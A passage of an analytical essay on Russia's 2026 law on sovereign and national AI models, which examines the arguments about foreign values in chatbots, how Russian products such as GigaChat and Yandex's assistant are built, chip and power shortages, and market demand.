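Human feedback then changes how the model responds. Evaluators compare possible answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Their preferences depend on who they are and on the developer's guidelines. The developer can also write principles for the model to learn, add hidden instructions to each conversation, or install filters that block an answer. A filter is fairly easy to change, but assumptions from the training text are much harder to find and remove because they are spread across the model's parameters.

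This makes the worry about foreign values plausible. A Russian teenager who asks ChatGPT about being gay will probably get a supportive answer, but a Russian publisher who printed the same words could be fined for "propaganda" of non-traditional relationships. One company's decisions about such answers, in which Russian voters have no say, can affect millions of private conversations.

But the same mechanism limits what a Russian developer can achieve. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, a critical reading of the March draft, points out that a scientific model would be useless without foreign research papers. Even a dataset that Russians compile in Moscow can consist largely of American text. A national model may even be built on a Chinese one, whose parameters already reflect the Chinese developer's feedback and rules. The values argument therefore fits that category poorly unless the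 Russian company retrains the model extensively.

### Evidence that a model's origin affects its answers

Western security agencies have made the same argument about Chinese models. Lithuania's State Security Department says in *The use of Chinese artificial intelligence chatbots presents challenges* that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen avoid some questions and give answers consistent with the Chinese regime's ideology. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek withheld important information about Estonian security and mixed Chinese propaganda into its answers (Välisluureamet, *Hiina tehisaru moonutab maailmapilti*, 2026). In *Risks to Kansans from DeepSeek*, Deal (2025) testified to Kansas legislators that the Chinese Communist Party could collect Kansans' data while giving them answers that suited the Party.

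These findings support the general claim that a model can reflect the politics of its country of origin. However, they come from agencies whose job is to warn about foreign influence, and they concern Chinese products, so they do not establish how far ChatGPT leans in any direction. Chinese developers also work under state censorship, so their models are better evidence of how political control affects a model than of how American companies behave.

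To test Nemkin's concern fairly, researchers would ask ChatGPT, GigaChat, YandexGPT and DeepSeek the same questions in Russian and in English, since a model may answer differently in each language. They would count refusals and missing facts, and have people from several countries judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The results could show whether the models differ and by how much, but not which of them had the right values, and disagreeing with an American model would not make a Russian one neutral.

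The test also would not show whether slanted answers change what users believe. In his interview of 10 June 2026, Nemkin wanted adults to protect children from harmful influence and explain AI to them, but he also thought children were quicker than adults to recognise AI-generated content (РИА Новости). On that view, teaching people to question chatbots from any country is at least part of the remedy.

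### Traditional values as a legal test

The Russian state's answer is to check sovereign and national models against both Russian law and traditional values under the 2026 law. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family, creative labour, collectivism, mercy, historical memory, the priority of the spiritual over the material, and human rights and freedoms.

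One objection is that a regulator cannot apply these values as legal categories. An inspector can establish whether a data centre is in Russia, but it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot gives the spiritual priority over the material. Suppose a user asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city and leave her elderly parents behind. Creative labour may favour going and a strong family may favour staying, and the decree does not rank them. Two examiners could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer, and the developer could not know in advance which one was right.

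Supporters could reply that courts already apply vague standards such as good faith, but courts give reasons, follow earlier decisions and hear appeals, so the standard becomes clearer over time. The government could get some of the same benefit by publishing its test questions and pass mark and allowing appeals. If a closed panel decides instead, the objection to a vague standard will be very strong, because developers will have to guess what the panel wants.

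Developers who have to guess will probably be overly cautious, which leads to the complaint that the requirement is censorship. A company that could lose state support over a few bad answers has good reason to make its model refuse whole subjects. Users would notice some of the refusals, but not the facts the model had learned to leave out. T-invariant describes a similar effect on people, saying that they already avoid topics they consider risky and that the March draft's rules on user liability would have made working with AI potentially dangerous. The drafters later removed the liability rules but kept the check on the models' values.

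The requirement to comply with Russian law may restrict political answers more than the values do. Since March 2022 Russia has punished "false information" about its armed forces, and courts have convicted people for writing about the killings of civilians in Bucha. A Russian company whose chatbot gave the Ukrainian account of those killings would be taking a legal risk, even if examiners decided that the chatbot reflected values such as mercy and historical memory.

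Every developer imposes rules, and OpenAI's are not neutral just because a private company wrote them. But a user who dislikes them can try another model, and the 2026 law leaves private Russians free to do so. They would have fewer models to choose from if foreign companies closed Russian accounts, and pupils would have no choice if the government made approved models compulsory in schools. Lithuania's State Security Department considers it censorship when a Chinese chatbot keeps its answers in line with the regime's ideology. The same could be said of a Russian chatbot trained to satisfy a state panel, and Russians would have as much reason to distrust its answers on politics as Estonians have to distrust DeepSeek's.

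## How independent and how good the Russian models are

The arguments about control, access and data favour a Russian chatbot only if Russian engineers can keep it running and improve it without foreign help, and if it is good enough for people to use. Nemkin thinks such products already exist, although he has said little about how Russian companies make them.

### What Nemkin has said in favour of domestic AI

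He endorsed domestic products most clearly in the interview of 9 June 2026. He said that Russia already had high-quality ones whose developers tried to take traditional values into account, and that the situation was different for products that used foreign language models. In an example quoted by ПРАЙМ, he said that a foreign-based neural network asked for a picture of a village house would very probably draw something like an American farm. The picture would then spread through advertising and other media, he said, and details like this gradually shape how children see the world.

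Nemkin praised these products without naming any. GigaChat and YandexGPT are the obvious candidates, but Boyarsky, the chairman of Nemkin's committee, was the one who praised Sber and Yandex by name that summer. Any quotation in which Nemkin champions GigaChat therefore needs to be checked carefully to confirm who said it.

His requests for support are just as general. The 2026 law includes some of the legal terms he found missing in June, and his September list of models, infrastructure and specialists had no details. He does not appear to have asked for subsidies, compulsory state purchases or limits on foreign competitors, or to have said who should pay for the infrastructure.

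On 13 October Nemkin said that AI could serve the Duma only as an assistant and could not pass laws in place of people. РИА Новости still called him a deputy, which suggests he kept his seat in the September election. His reported point was about the limits of AI, not whose AI the Duma should use, though an assistant for parliament would be an easy first order for a state that wanted to help Russian developers.

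### How a Chinese model becomes a Russian product

A developer who trains a language model from scratch starts with random parameters, also called weights. Training the model to predict text produces a base model and takes most of the computing power. Fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples and human feedback, takes much less.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, another company can skip most of the expensive stage. It can download the weights, train the model further on Russian text, fine-tune it with its own examples and rules, and run the result on its own servers under its own brand.

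Adapting an open model can involve serious engineering. Researchers at HSE University in Moscow are adapting one to Russian scientific terminology. Their version runs 2.7 times faster than the original and needs 73% less memory, so it works on cheaper hardware.

Yandex has openly described doing this on a larger scale. According to its documentation, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), the company started one training run with the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For Alice AI LLM, the model behind its current assistant, it started from the much larger Qwen3-235B. Yandex says a full training cycle from those weights takes an order of magnitude less time than one from random weights.

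According to bne IntelliNews, Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested five leading Russian products and concluded that four of them used Qwen. The four were Yandex's assistant, T-Pro from T-Bank, Cotype from the mobile operator MTS and BerryLM from the online retailer Wildberries. The exception was Sber's GigaChat.

In most of the Russian market, the same product is both domestic and based on a foreign language model, so the distinction Nemkin drew in June between the two does not hold. Retraining on Russian material may help such a product draw a better village house, but Alibaba's engineers chose what it was taught first.

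Depending on Qwen is still less risky than depending on ChatGPT. Alibaba cannot remotely switch off a copy that Yandex has downloaded, and the rest of the work happens in Russia. But Alibaba could stop publishing new weights. Yandex would then have to keep improving an ageing base model or train a new one from scratch, which it says would take about ten times as long on the same hardware.

### GigaChat and the Yandex models layer by layer

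GigaChat is more independent because its base weights are Sber's own. *GigaChat Family*, by Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, describes an earlier generation that used a "mixture of experts". Such a model contains many small sub-networks but activates only a few for each piece of text, so it can be large without needing as much computing power to run, which suits a developer who is short of chips.

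GigaChat's developers have acknowledged that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that also uses a mixture of experts, "inspired" theirs, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Borrowing a published design, which specifies how the network is arranged, is very different from borrowing weights, because Sber still had to gather the data and train the model. It could do so again.

| Layer | GigaChat | Yandex's Alisa AI |
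|---|---|---|
| Chips | Foreign | Foreign |
| Data centres | In Russia | In Russia |
| Training software | Probably foreign open-source tools | Probably foreign open-source tools |
| Network design | Sber's, influenced by DeepSeek V3 | Alibaba's |
| Training data | Sber's selection | Alibaba's selection, then Yandex's |
| Base weights | Sber's | Alibaba's, which Yandex trained further |
| Fine-tuning | Sber | Yandex |
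| Hosting | Sber | Yandex |

The software entries are inferred from common practice, since almost every developer of large models uses open-source tools of American origin, such as PyTorch.

Under the 2026 law, Yandex's assistant cannot be a sovereign model while it is built on Qwen, because it contains a foreign component and Yandex cannot repeat Alibaba's part of the training. It should be able to qualify as a national model, since Alibaba published these Qwen models under an open licence. It is still unclear which "essential characteristics" a Russian company must control. Yandex easily meets this condition if the government's list covers only fine-tuning and filters, but would have difficulty if the list included the network's design. The same applies to T-Pro and Cotype.

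GigaChat has a good claim to sovereign status, though this depends on what counts as a component. On 7 July Tkachev, a member of Nemkin's committee, gave a very strict interpretation, saying that everything in a sovereign model, from the hardware to the "brains", is made in Russia (Рубанов, 2026, *В ГД раскрыли понятия суверенных и национальных моделей ИИ*). No large Russian model would pass that test, because Russia does not make suitable chips. But the act appears to set no condition on chips, so GigaChat's hardware probably does not disqualify it.

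Politicians have used the terms more loosely. Теляшев reports that on 8 July, the day the Duma passed the law, Boyarsky said Sber and Yandex were both developing "sovereign" models and that only three countries could boast of having their own. Yandex's main model probably did not qualify as sovereign under the bill that his committee was handling. He was also wrong about the three countries, since Pantserev counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025 alone.

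The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, predicted on 26 November that Russia would have at least two sovereign models, from several companies (quoted by RT). He expects to register the first in spring 2027, together with several national ones, according to Церковный (2026) in the magazine Профиль. If GigaChat is the only current candidate, another company must train a competitive model from scratch in a few months or already be preparing one. Otherwise the register's officials would have to interpret the rules generously.

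### Chips, electricity and money

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said on 24 November that Russia had the full technological chain for creating its own AI models, according to РИА Новости. This claim is defensible for data, training and hosting, where at least Sber can do all the work in Russia, but it is false for hardware.

Most developers prefer chips from the American company Nvidia, but sanctions have barred its A100 and H100 from Russia since 2022. Russian companies got around the embargo for years through grey-market imports. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that this trade has fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. According to bne IntelliNews, Nvidia can also use network delays to tell which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia. Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first, so Russian buyers wait years. Russia's own Baikal accelerators are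 not due until around 2029 or 2030, and their design is already behind Nvidia's latest.

This kind of shortage weakens the case for Russian models as insurance against a cut-off. Sber's existing chips would keep working, so GigaChat would survive a complete embargo. But chips wear out and each new generation of models needs more of them, so a foreign government can still make GigaChat fall further behind by restricting the supply.

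More money would only partly help. In July, bne IntelliNews put the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were then planning at least $635 billion in capital spending for 2026, and have since raised their plans. The $635 billion is more than 250 times the Russian budget, though the comparison is rough because the American figure includes buildings and other equipment.

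Electricity is another limit. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. The American company xAI already runs a single campus near Memphis at about the same level, 1.3 gigawatts. Around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work, utilities are refusing to connect new data centres for lack of spare capacity.

Sber and Yandex have asked the state for help. Citing sources of the business outlet RBC, www1.ru (2026) reports that the two companies proposed either an investment programme of 400 billion roubles a year or 450 billion roubles for a data centre that several companies could share. At November's exchange rate, 400 billion roubles is about $4.9 billion, which is two to three times the Russian companies' combined hardware budget but less than 1% of what the four American companies planned to spend. In March the authorities were not ready to provide the money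 and instead discussed tax breaks and measures to stimulate demand.

The specialists Nemkin wants are also hard to keep, and training more engineers will not do much for Russian AI if the best of them leave. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, Kiselev (2026) writes that huge numbers of specialists have emigrated since the invasion of Ukraine. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that signed a multi-billion-dollar contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

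### How good the models are

Officials and developers described the quality of Russian models quite differently within a week in September. On the 24th, Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said that Russian models competed with foreign ones and surpassed them in some areas, Ведомости reports. On the 29th, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told a cybersecurity conference that developing Russian AI was very difficult in current conditions. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, agreed (Убодоев (2026), *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США*). Participants at the conference accepted that Russia was already behind the United States and China and that a lack of computing power would widen the gap, according to BFM.ru.

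Both accounts can be true. A model trained on more Russian text could beat ChatGPT on Russian case law or school literature and still be much worse at programming. The developers' admission deserves more weight, because companies do not usually say publicly that their products are behind. But Sber and Yandex had asked the state for hundreds of billions of roubles that year, so they also had a reason to stress the shortage of computing power.

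Церковный tags his report of Shadayev's November speech with "GPU shortage" and "lag of 6–8 months". The second tag appears to estimate how far Russian models trail the leading ones. A lag that short would be respectable for a country under embargo, but it is hard to reconcile with Yandex's published method. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so if Alisa AI still started from those weights in November 2026, its base was 19 months old, and Yandex's own training would have had to make up most of that gap.

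Few independent benchmarks compare the current Russian models with the best American and Chinese ones. The most direct evidence comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests, in which GigaChat performed worse than its rivals and failed some fairly basic tasks. These tests were much smaller than a proper benchmark, and the newspaper opposes the Russian government. Still, the result is what one would expect if Sber had to train GigaChat from scratch with few chips while its competitors started from a strong Chinese model.

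If that is right, a ministry that must use a sovereign model would get the most fully Russian product but possibly the weakest answers. A ministry free to use a national model could get a better one, but it would depend on Alibaba. Nemkin has not said which he would choose. His concern about control over critical systems suggests the sovereign model, but he also warned in June against falling behind other countries.

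### What Russians use

Russian models do better on popularity. A survey in June 2026 ranked Alisa AI and GigaChat ahead of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and found that people were starting to use AI at work without waiting for their employers to provide it, according to VerKo (2026), in *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini*. The ranking does not show how large the lead was, and its value depends on who took part and who paid for the survey. A survey of Yandex's or Sber's own customers, for example, would favour those companies' products.

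Restrictions on foreign services explain some of the lead. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so users there normally need a VPN, and a foreign bank card to pay for the full version. Users of Alisa AI and GigaChat need neither. People also come across the Russian models in products they already use, such as Yandex's search engine, and Sber sells a television with GigaChat on it. The wave of Claude closures in October came after the survey, so it cannot have affected the results.

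DeepSeek also came behind the domestic products, even though Russians can use it free and without a VPN, so blocked access does not explain its position. According to the Gaidar Institute, DeepSeek's website received about 351 million visits in March 2026, and 10.4% of them, more than 36 million, came from Russia. If each user opened the site once every working day, those Russian visits came from fewer than two million people. Convenience, familiarity and good Russian probably explain part of the domestic products' lead.

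The survey also seems to conflict with Solar's traffic data, in which almost half of the confidential material went through ChatGPT, but the two measure different things. Many people may ask Alisa AI for quick answers and use ChatGPT for long reports or code. Russian products would then have more users, while ChatGPT would still handle much of the demanding work, where suddenly losing access does the most harm.

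### The industry's objections and the argument from demand

Russian companies criticised the March draft as infeasible. The state-controlled oil company Rosneft argued that developing AI in isolation from the rest of the world was technically unworkable, and that Russia had too little computing infrastructure and too few suitable Russian-language datasets. It asked for permission to train on public internet data, including Wikipedia, wherever the servers were. The Association of European Businesses, the Chamber of Commerce and Industry and a group of digital platforms added that no existing Russian model met the standard for sovereignty. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026) relays these objections from The Moscow Times.

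They also expected higher costs, because a company that had to replace a working foreign model would pay for the new one, for moving its software and for the delay to its products. Business groups warned that some AI projects would move abroad and that Russian patients could lose access to advanced diagnostic tools.

The final law addressed many of these complaints. Its rule on training data is close to what Rosneft wanted, and the national category gives Qwen-based products a legal status. The objection about computing power remains, because changing the definitions does not provide more chips. Whether the warnings about cost prove right now depends on how many organisations the government requires to switch.

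Supporters of domestic AI answer that developers need customers first. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or ten million, so each new customer makes the next model easier to afford. Users also show developers where the model fails. Boyarsky's wish to move as many citizens, companies and state bodies as possible onto Russian models follows this logic. Moving them also costs the state budget little, which helps explain why officials turned to this approach after declining to fund the data centre.

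The government has chosen a limited version, in which only critical infrastructure and sensitive sectors may have to switch. On 6 October Mishustin said the government would encourage other companies to follow, but "the choice remains theirs" (Замахина, 2026, *Мишустин: Нельзя допустить зависимость России от чужих ИИ-технологий*). He also wanted federal, regional and municipal institutions to have access to AI without building their own computing capacity, which would make the state a large customer for whoever provides it.

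Guaranteed demand does less to improve Russian models when developers are short of chips. A chip running a model for a ministry cannot be used to train the next GigaChat at the same time. If thousands of schools and hospitals switch to Russian models before developers can buy more chips, the developers will earn more money but may have less computing power left to improve their models. The extra revenue will solve this only if they can find someone willing to sell them chips.

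Captive customers also have less power to demand a better product. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch and chairs the developers' association, argued that the bill would cement a monopoly of Sber and Yandex and lead to "the collapse of the domestic AI industry", bne IntelliNews reports. Her prediction is extreme, and smaller developers can still build on Qwen and apply for national status. But few of them could afford to train a sovereign model, so any market the government reserves for sovereign models might have only one or two sellers. Shadayev says he wants as many Russian products on the register as possible for the sake of competition, and Nemkin welcomed competition between Russian companies in 2025. Both positions are reasons to admit national models wherever the security risk allows it.

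Kiselev doubts that protection can produce strong companies in a country with weak property rights. He compares Russia with Iran, where sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s until members of the elite seized the businesses and many founders gave up. He considers GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. Supporters could accept that description and still want it, because a model for ministries and power stations does not need to succeed abroad. It must still keep improving, though, and for that Sber needs chips that neither the new law nor more Russian users can provide.
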